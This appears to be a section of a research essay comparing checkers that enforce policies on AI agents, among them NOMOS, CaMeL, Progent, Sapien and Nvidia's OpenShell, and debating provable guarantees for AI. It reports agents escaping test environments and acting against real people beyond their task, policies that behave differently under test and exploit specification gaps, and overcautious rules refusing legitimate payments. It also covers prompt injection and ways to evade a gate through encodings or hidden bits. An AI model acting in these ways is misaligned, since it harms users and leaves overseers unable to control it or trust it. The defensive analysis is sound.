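NOMOS converts a company's written policy into rules. A model matches each sentence to a condition from a fixed list five times. A simple program then checks whether each draft rule could work at all, and the software keeps the versions that win a majority vote. The check found structural defects in 29 of 79 draft rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop. In one case, the policy required authenticating the user first, and the draft rule blocked every tool until that had happened, including the two that look the user up, so no conversation could have continued. Another draft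 required the user's confirmation just to check a flight's status.

The program examines rules one at a time, so it can miss two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other. It also can't detect a rule that runs correctly but misstates the policy. To find such rules, Yu and colleagues replay the rules on records of an agent that ran without them, and look for actions the rules would have refused in conversations that ended well. One rule reversed a telecoms policy's instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, and would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. This test for overcaution takes little effort, and any company with old transcripts can run it.

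In simulated customer service, NOMOS reduced the share of record-changing actions that broke policy from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline agent and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the shop agent. The airline agent also completed more tasks on several measures. According to Yu and colleagues, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found a similar gain when four hand-written checks raised one model's success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. The paper attributes this gain to blocking actions that would have silently corrupted the records and made the task impossible to finish. A checker can therefore improve performance when the agent's errors often cause failure.

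### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates making decisions from reading untrusted text. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes CaMeL's two models as a planner that never sees tool output and a quarantined model that reads the output but makes no decisions.

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the invoice in Acme's latest email. The planner writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the amount and pays Acme. The quarantined model reads the email and returns only the amount. If the email also contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, nothing is forwarded, because the program has no step for that. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and checks that record at every tool call. It could refuse to pay an account number taken from an email.

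Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77 percent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, compared with 84 percent without the defence. Yu and colleagues report that the drop in tasks solved ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points across six model configurations, and that successful attacks fell to zero for some models.

An attacker can still supply wrong data. If the email gives a false amount, the plan stays the same and the user overpays, unless another rule limits the amount. Tiffany and colleagues also point out that CaMeL fixes the order of steps in advance, which suits tasks that the planner can foresee. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and that some of the language's features make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow.

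*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) groups CaMeL with FIDES, which labels data by how confidential and trustworthy it is. Someone has to label each source beforehand, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that designers still need principled ways to relax the labels when that is safe. A more basic problem, according to Tiffany and colleagues, is that label-based systems approve any action that untrusted data hasn't influenced. Such systems therefore don't stop an agent that makes a harmful mistake on its own.

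### Permissions that change during a task

Progent starts with permissions that a model derives from the user's request. If the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, the agent can at first only search for that email. Once the agent has read the list, the model proposes further permissions, such as posting a summary to the user's own chat account.

An attacker could use the same process to gain permissions. Progent therefore passes each proposed change to a solver, a program that can determine whether one set of logical conditions permits anything that another doesn't. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P permits, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when:

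A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval, so the agent's permissions can't grow without it, even if an attacker has fooled the model that proposes the changes. This is an inductive guarantee like the one for RSS, but it covers only permissions and is far narrower than the proofs some researchers propose for whole AI systems. It also doesn't establish that the initial permissions were right.

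In AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9 percent of the time without Progent and 1.0 percent of the time with it when every expansion of permissions was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the permissions, no attacks succeeded, and only 6 percent of changes needed a decision. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because malicious text could cause an update to loosen the rules. The solver check in the current version deals with this, as long as the person approving expansions reads them.

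Progent checks each tool call separately, while Sapien, developed by Tiffany and colleagues, mostly at Google, checks whether the policy permits the whole sequence of calls so far. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first list the invoices, and may then pay only Acme an amount from that list. If the user asks the agent to follow a document for part of the task, Sapien leaves that part of the policy blank and fills it in after the agent has fetched the document. Sapien also shows the agent the policy in advance, much as a shield can give a learner a list of safe actions.

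Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent, then looking for any permitted sequence of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal. This is a stricter test than planting an injection and checking whether the agent follows it, and it resembles the worst-case reasoning behind RSS. Sapien ruled out 93 to 95 percent of attacks on AgentDojo's 97 short tasks, depending on the model. On Toolathlon, where tasks take dozens of steps, it ruled out 62 to 85 percent. A simple list of permitted tools for each task ruled out 83 to 87 percent on AgentDojo and 22 to 35 percent on Toolathlon.

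Sapien's policies only slightly reduced the number of completed tasks, by 1 to 5 of the 97 in AgentDojo. But Sapien is slow because a model has to write each policy. The average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with a policy, up from 12 to 62 without one.

### Refusing, undoing or asking

When a call breaks a rule, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or refuse the call and tell the agent why. By default it refuses and explains, so the agent can try another way. In Sapien's tests on long tasks, agents resolved 84 percent of refusals within one retry. On the short tasks, agents made a permitted call after only 17 of 54 refusals. The refused call was usually the change the user had asked for, so the agent had no alternative.

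Refusing an action leaves things as they are, which is usually safer than stopping a car in traffic, but it can still do harm halfway through a task. If an agent cancels a hotel booking and the checker then refuses the replacement, the user has nowhere to stay. When one action depends on another like this, the checker should confirm that it would permit the second before it permits the first, just as the Munich driving checker requires a verified escape before the car proceeds.

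A system can undo an agent's action only if engineers have prepared for it. AgentSpec can run a preset corrective action, which might restore a file from a backup, but no program can take back an email that someone has read. It is better to make actions reversible beforehand, for instance by moving deleted files to a bin or holding payments for an hour.

Asking a person for approval is a poor substitute for a checker. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who at first catches 90 percent of bad requests but becomes less careful as requests accumulate. Without a checker screening requests first, a fully compromised agent always got a severe action approved eventually. Even a reviewer who stayed equally careful approved one in 92.6 percent of runs, because the agent could keep asking. A driving checker with random errors fails for the same reason. A fixed limit on requests per task,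 after which the software refuses automatically, bounds the chance that a severe action is approved.

A reviewer did help when added behind the researchers' strictest checker, reducing average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on the 10-point scale. The checker had already blocked every severe action, so the gain came from reviewing minor ones after the agent had read untrusted text. These figures depend on assumptions about how people tire, which the researchers didn't measure.

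### An illustration: a transfer limit that works like a safe distance

Suppose a company lets an agent send transfers of up to $500. A person reviews each transfer afterwards and can stop the agent, but the review takes 3 minutes. The company wants to keep its possible loss under $5,000.

The review time plays the part of the response time ρ, because losses continue until somebody reacts. If the agent sends *r* transfers a minute, and all of them turn out to be bad, then:

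possible loss = $500 × *r* × 3

The loss stays under $5,000 only if *r* is below 3.33, so the agent may send about three transfers a minute. That makes nine transfers in 3 minutes, or $4,500.

The exact wording of the rule matters, as it did for RSS. If the checker restarts its count every clock minute, the agent can make 12 transfers, or $6,000, in just over 2 minutes by sending three at the end of one minute, three in each of the next two, and three at the start of the fourth. A limit of nine transfers in any 3-minute period prevents this.

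The reviewers also have to keep up with the transfers. If three transfers arrive each minute and each takes 3 minutes to review, nine reviewers must work at once. With only one, 160 transfers would be waiting after an hour, and the last of them would wait about eight hours. The loss limit would no longer hold, because the 3-minute assumption would be false.

Counting the money directly is safer. The checker could permit a transfer only if its amount plus the total of all transfers still awaiting review stays under $5,000. The limit then holds even when reviews are slow, but the agent has to wait longer when staff are short. Paying 200 invoices of $500 would take just over an hour with nine reviewers and about ten hours with one.

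The guarantee holds only if every payment passes through the checker, reviewers recognise every bad transfer, and an order to stop takes effect at once. All the company's agents must also share one total, since ten agents with separate totals could lose $45,000. The rule limits only the size of the loss. Nine payments of $500 to a thief would comply with it, so the company also needs a rule about recipients.

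### Keeping the checker out of reach

A checker written as instructions in the agent's prompt is easy to defeat, because the agent reads those instructions alongside the attacker's text. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) keeps the rules in a separate program that no text can override, and blocks the agent's actions if that program has an error. The model that writes the rules needs protection too. Sapien's rule-writing model normally receives only the user's request and the tool documentation, so an attacker's web page can't influence the policy unless the user has delegated part of the task to that page.

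Nvidia launched the Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026, after several AI companies had reported agents breaking out of their test environments. Nvidia (2026) argues that agents need independent controls for the same reason that browsers isolate web pages, because the web didn't become safe by having developers promise to behave. The platform has two main parts:

- OpenShell, an open-source program, runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to files and networks.
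- Sentry monitors and restricts the agent from a separate processor, the BlueField-4. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, this processor sits on the machine's only path to the AI model.

Nvidia's *OpenShell* page describes a sandbox that denies access by default. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks each outgoing request, and can let an agent read from a service while blocking changes to it. The supervisor also holds the real passwords and adds them only to requests it has approved, so an agent that gets around the rules still doesn't have them. A policy prover checks whether a set of permissions stays within the operator's limits and, if not, gives an example of an action that would exceed them.

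This design separates the checker from the agent more thoroughly than the others do, and separate hardware offers some protection if the main computer's software fails. But the prover covers only the permissions represented in Nvidia's software, and a permitted request can still carry the wrong content. Wheatley (2026), in *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents*, calls OpenShell "watertight", which is premature. Nvidia's OpenShell page has no figures for attacks blocked or tasks lost. Nvidia also sells the hardware that Sentry runs on, although OpenShell works with other companies' processors.

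### Comparing the results

| System | Property enforced | Tasks lost to caution | Attacks or errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentSpec, household tasks | No action breaks a hand-written rule | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | None in ten hazard categories |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo | Untrusted text can't change the plan | Tasks completed fell from 84% to 77% | False data within a permitted plan |
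| Progent, AgentDojo | Permissions grow only with approval | Tasks completed fell from 79.4% to 76.3% | 1.0% of attacks succeeded |
| NOMOS, AgentDojo banking | No action breaks the written policy | Tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8% | No attacks succeeded, but 8 of 288 runs paid a known payee the wrong money |
| Sapien, AgentDojo | The sequence of actions fits the request | 1 to 5 of 97 tasks | 5% to 7% of attacks remained possible |
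| Sapien, Toolathlon | The same | 2 of 80 runs | 15% to 38% of attacks remained possible |
| Nvidia's OpenShell | Access stays within set permissions | No figures | No figures |

The last column mixes results from two kinds of test. For Progent and NOMOS, it gives the share of attacks that succeeded against a particular agent, which might have ignored some of them anyway. Sapien's figures are based on the assumption that the agent does whatever the attacker wants. Progent's 1.0 percent therefore doesn't show that it is safer than Sapien.

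*Bounded Agents* (2026) comes closer to Sapien's assumption. Its tests simulated a compromised agent by inserting the attacker's tool call after the first legitimate one. Unauthorised transfers succeeded in 75 percent of cases without the checker and in none with it.

Results also change with the model and the task. Yu and colleagues reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller open model. The attack success rate fell from 46.5 to 5.6 percent, but the task completion rate also fell by 16.7 percentage points. Most of the attacks that still succeeded exploited requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which don't name an account. Progent derives its permissions from the request, so it had no account to check the recipient against. NOMOS blocked these attacks because its rule permits payments only to accounts that the user named or that appear in the transaction history.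 It also refused one legitimate bill payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. The comparison covers only 16 tasks, and Yu and colleagues ran it to evaluate NOMOS, their own system.

NOMOS was much more restrictive in AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks. One version let attackers carry out an action in 15 of 105 cases. Correcting a single rule reduced that to zero but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1 to 14.3 percent. Few people would use an agent that completes so few tasks, and *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* reports from field testing that developers switch protection off entirely when policies are too narrow.

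Hand-written policies still tend to be tighter than those a model chooses. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) enforces a fixed policy while the model generates its output. With hand-written policies, no attack succeeded in any of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, even when the attacker knew about the defence. When a language model selected the policy, attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded in about 10 percent of banking cases.

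Most of the attacks that Sapien can't rule out depend on the meaning of the content (82 percent on AgentDojo and 84 percent on Toolathlon). In one example, the user asks for a walking route across a campus, and the attacker gets the agent to write one through dangerous construction zones. The agent uses the right tool and saves the right file, so the tool call meets every condition. Sapien can use a second model to check whether the content matches the request, but that model reads the same untrusted text and can also be wrong. Aljumaily and colleagues found that similar attacks got past their strictest checker, including false reports and permitted emails with harmful links, and concluded that further checks on the arguments of tool calls can't stop them.

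## Judging how far a guarantee can reach for general AI agents

Driving is easier to check than the content of an agent's output because two cars either collide or they don't. Driving also has five features that make proofs practical, and agents share them to very different degrees. The table compares an agent that writes a company's software, one that pays its invoices, and one that advises the public on health and money.

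| Feature of driving | Coding agent | Payments agent | Advice agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few variables and known physics | Exact rules, but a vast number of possible states | Yes for amounts and accounts, no for whether a debt is real | No |
| Short horizon | No | Mostly | No |
| A fallback that is usually safe | Mostly, before release | Mostly | Often, but not in emergencies |
| Agreed norms of fault | For some security properties | Mostly | Only in regulated professions |
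| Others are careless but rarely hostile | No | No | Partly |

### Physics, horizons and fallbacks

The RSS following rule uses a gap, two speeds and four limits, which are related by elementary mechanics. Checking a ledger is even simpler because it doesn't require estimating friction. A checker can therefore prove that an agent pays only approved suppliers and stays within a spending limit, but not that the suppliers delivered the goods.

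Software also follows exact rules. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote security software, including encryption and internet protocols, in a language designed for verification, and an automatic prover determined whether the code was correct. The guarantee covers the finished program, but not what an agent does while writing it, such as deleting files or uploading a password.

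Engineers can limit that second danger by confining the agent. In August 2026 Proofcraft (2026), which works on the seL4 kernel, completed a proof that, on a common family of processors, the kernel stops programs from learning information without authorisation. The proof holds under a published list of assumptions. The kernel doesn't stop an agent from misusing information it is authorised to read.

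The effect of advice depends on who receives it and what they do with it. Telling someone to stop taking a medicine could save one patient and kill another, and no equation describes both how the patient's body will respond and what the patient will do next.

With Intel's starting values, a car travelling at 25 m/s needs at most about eight seconds to react and stop, so the RSS proof never has to cover a longer period. The outcome of an AI agent's action can take much longer to settle. Many payments become final within days, but faulty code can run for years before it receives the input that triggers the fault, and pension advice may take decades to turn out badly. A proof about a program can cover all those years if it covers every input, but a proof about the program's effects on people would have to predict what happens during that time.

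Refusing is usually a safe fallback for agents, but it can do harm when a task is urgent. A refusal that delays payroll hurts employees, and one that blocks an urgent security repair leaves the vulnerability open. An advice agent that refuses to discuss chest pain may delay a call for an ambulance. Designers can list such cases in advance and give each its own fallback.

### Fault and hostility

Courts and insurers have long experience of deciding who caused a crash. A company can write similar rules for payments, stating who may approve which amounts, and an auditor can tell from the records who broke them. Programmers agree on some properties, such as that a program should never read memory outside its own area, but they have no comparable definition of good design. The professional duties of doctors and financial advisers depend on judgements about a particular patient or client.

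Adversaries make the biggest difference, because a low failure rate doesn't mean failures will stay rare when someone is looking for them. A developer can state as a known risk that one driver in a million brakes harder than the formula assumes, since drivers don't choose their braking to defeat the formula. But a fraudster who discovers the one invoice layout in a million that gets past a payments checker can use it every time.

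Searching for such gaps has also become easier. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that two OpenAI models beat the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built to test hacking ability. Designers can no longer assume that only rare experts can find a flaw. Advice agents probably attract fewer thieves, but some users will try to extract dangerous instructions, and sellers may plant web pages to get their products recommended.

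### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose giving AI systems in general the kind of quantitative guarantee that engineers expect for aircraft. The proposal has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
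- The verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

RSS fits this pattern. Its world model is the equations of motion and the assumed limits, its specification forbids collisions that the car causes, and a theorem prover can act as the verifier. The AI can be a learned policy that nobody understands, as with a driving envelope.

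The paper ranks the options for each part. Specifications run from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in every context. A transfer limit written in code would be at level 3, which is for hand-written rules about limited properties. A plain-English instruction to be harmless, interpreted by another AI, is at level 2. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10, and the paper counts only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees, well above ordinary testing.

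The world model can contain a set of possible human behaviours rather than an exact prediction, and the verifier then has to establish safety for every behaviour in the set. RSS does this by assuming the front car may brake at any rate up to B.

Doubt about the world model weakens the guarantee in a way that engineers can calculate. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least:

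(1 − ε)^*n*

With ε at one in 1,000, the result is 98 percent for an agent that takes 20 actions and 37 percent for one that takes 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest authorising an AI for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. The benefit comes from comparing the model with events after each run, and stopping or correcting the model when they disagree. Splitting 1,000 actions into fifty runs of 20 does not help by itself, because fifty runs at 98 percent each still combine to about 37 percent.

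The specification is the hardest part for an advice agent. A verifier would need a very detailed model of the world to prove that advice is never harmful. A developer could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may stop tracking harm once the AI optimises for it, because the AI could reduce complaints by telling people what they want to hear.

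Verification has advanced faster than the other two parts, as Philipp's project illustrates. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes extracting the method a small neural network had learned for addition, rewriting it as ordinary code, and proving that the code adds any numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example, but argues from such work that general AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as untested drugs are. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models in a form that software can analyse formally, and correct them as they gain experience. The paper sets out a research direction rather than a finished system.

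### Is the world too complicated to model?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Dickson doubts that, even with such rules, anyone could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove much about AI in the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, noting that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

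Their paper gives three replies to the general objection. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. Second, an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans only if the world were predictable, which suggests that accurate enough models are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and in this one they are at least written down.

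The reply about dangerous plans is the weakest, because a safety proof has to cover every route to harm, while an AI needs only one that works and can adjust its plan along the way. The point about explicit assumptions is sound, and RSS is a good example, since critics found its weak points by reading its conditions. But a stated assumption can still be false, and readers may miss a bad assumption behind an exact-looking probability.

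Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI researcher, is more sceptical in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds says that one biological proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes using AI to build verified software, but argues that this doesn't replace work on the safety of general AI and that a plan to build only verified tools would lose out to more capable systems.

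Whether the biological objection holds depends on which property engineers try to prove. To prove that a DNA synthesiser can never make anything dangerous, they would need to know which sequences are dangerous. A proof that it makes nothing until a screening program has approved the order only has to cover software and hardware. Such a proof is useful, though the screening program can still miss a pathogen. On competitiveness, Dalrymple and colleagues expect developers to recover much of the cost by reusing specifications and verification methods for later systems. This would help more with repeated, well-defined tasks than with open-ended work that has no specification to reuse.

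### What the UK programme has tried

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been testing these ideas since mid-2024 in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its output. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would work on guarantees for safety-critical uses.

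Before any general gatekeeper existed, ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition to develop specialised machine learning for its Safeguarded AI programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that AI had improved faster than expected and that ordinary commercial models would probably soon have the required abilities. ARIA moved the money into tools for writing, storing and checking proofs.

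Nora Ammann, the next director, also gave a political reason in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, writing that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. When a model is openly available, users can run it without a gatekeeper and so bypass the protection.

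ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes a £20 million call for work in eight-week sprints. ARIA has since chosen eight projects, worth £22 million, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. *Safeguarded AI* lists a separate Oxford project on the formal certification of AI agents among the theory work ARIA funds.

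This change of direction moves the programme towards software, where the rules are exact. ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI and to politics, so it isn't evidence that guarantees for general agents are impossible. Ammann cites a good precedent for verified software, an American defence programme in which verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann also warns that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine. ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027 and hasn't yet produced a general agent with a broad safety guarantee.

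### The argument over provably safe cars

In September 2024 David Manheim, a supporter of this research, posted *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI safety. He wanted a practical example of provable safety in the physical world. His design starts with a verified kernel and adds measured failure rates for the sensors. Simple code, proved correct, then restricts a learned driver to actions that RSS permits.

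The original post said that if everyone followed the rules, RSS cars "will only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect". A commenter named Oliver called this a total misrepresentation. Oliver wrote that the road might be more slippery than the car estimates, or the software might misread the road layout even if every sensor works. Oliver also said that RSS didn't mention pedestrians. Manheim replied that the RSS paper does, and Oliver objected that it covers them only briefly and assumes that they obey its rules too.

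Manheim narrowed the claim by changing "have" to "cause", adding exceptions for events such as pedestrians jumping out and lightning strikes, and putting "modulo assumptions" in the title. In defense of this, Manheim argued that if safety meant no harm at all, the only safe AI would be a dictator able to control every outcome.

Oliver was right about the original sentence, and the correction doesn't fully answer the point about slippery roads. A car that overestimates its grip and runs into the vehicle ahead has caused the crash, even if its sensors are perfect and nearby drivers obey the law. Manheim would cover this with ordinary engineering failure rates, which is reasonable but adds a statistical estimate to the proof. Another commenter asked who causes a crash on ice if the city could have salted the road earlier. RSS settles such questions by definition, in a way people may not accept.

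Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, made a broader objection. Safety engineering deals well with known hazards, but a car also meets things that nobody anticipated, and its perception software isn't guaranteed to recognise them as new. Dietterich concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". Manheim agreed in general but said the post made a narrower claim. Dietterich also suggested the phrase "modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. The two positions are compatible, because a conditional guarantee can hold even if its conditions don't cover the whole world.

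Another commenter argued that the gate would either restrict the car so much that it drove badly or permit actions that nobody could prove were safe. Manheim replied that most of the RSS rules amount to limiting speed, which is easy to check. For driving, the evidence mostly favours Manheim. The Munich checker rarely rejected ordinary human driving, although its proof assumes that other people obey the law.

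The objection is much stronger for language. One participant noted that a model can answer in an encoding such as base64, which represents data as letters, digits and symbols, so the gate would have to decode every encoding the model might use. Manheim proposed rejecting anything unintelligible, but this would still miss messages hidden in ordinary-looking output.

Dalrymple suggested a way to limit the messages an AI could hide in its answers. If only one answer meets the specification, the AI can't hide anything in its choice of answer. If *N* answers meet it, the choice can carry log₂ *N* bits. A plan with ten steps that work in any order has 3,628,800 versions, enough to carry about 22 bits, but sorting the steps into a standard order removes this capacity. Dalrymple thought perhaps 2 bits a day would be acceptable. This approach could work for a delivery schedule, but a page of advice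 has far too many acceptable wordings.

### When the policy looks for gaps

So far the hostile party has been an outsider, but a learned policy may also find gaps in its own rules, without any hostile intent, because training that rewards results also rewards any permitted shortcut. RSS, for example, lets a car pull out ahead of traffic that has priority if that traffic has room to stop. Suppose one driver in 10,000 reacts too late. A car that relies on this permission once a week will meet such a driver about once in 190 years. If training teaches the car to save time by pulling out this way ten times a day, it will meet one about every three years. The car still complies with the rule each time, but it now relies far more often on the assumption that other drivers will react in time.

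Proofs about code have the same weakness. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple said that a trusted proof checker is much harder for an AI to trick than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But the AI can still exploit the specification. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The model can also leave out lower-level details. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

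AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking test in which the institute gave AI agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, beyond the limits of their task. AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and added live monitoring. The incident shows that a task description is a poor boundary, though it doesn't show that the agents set out to defeat a rule.

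Testing is weaker evidence about a policy of this kind, because the policy might recognise a test and behave differently in it. The policy's stated reasoning isn't a safe substitute, because reading a model's beliefs is an unsolved problem and a policy that had found a useful gap could gain by giving an innocent explanation. A checker that accepted explanations as evidence would give the policy another way to exploit it.

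Designers should therefore assume that the policy will choose the worst action the rules permit, and ask how useful the guarantee would still be. For a payments agent it can be very useful, since a cap on unreviewed transfers limits the loss even if every payment goes to a thief. A coding agent in a verified sandbox can't reach outside systems as long as the sandbox's assumptions hold, but it may still write code that meets a careless specification without doing what its users wanted. A medical adviser restricted to doses from an approved table would give only correct doses, but it could still do harm by leaving out a warning that a particular patient needed.
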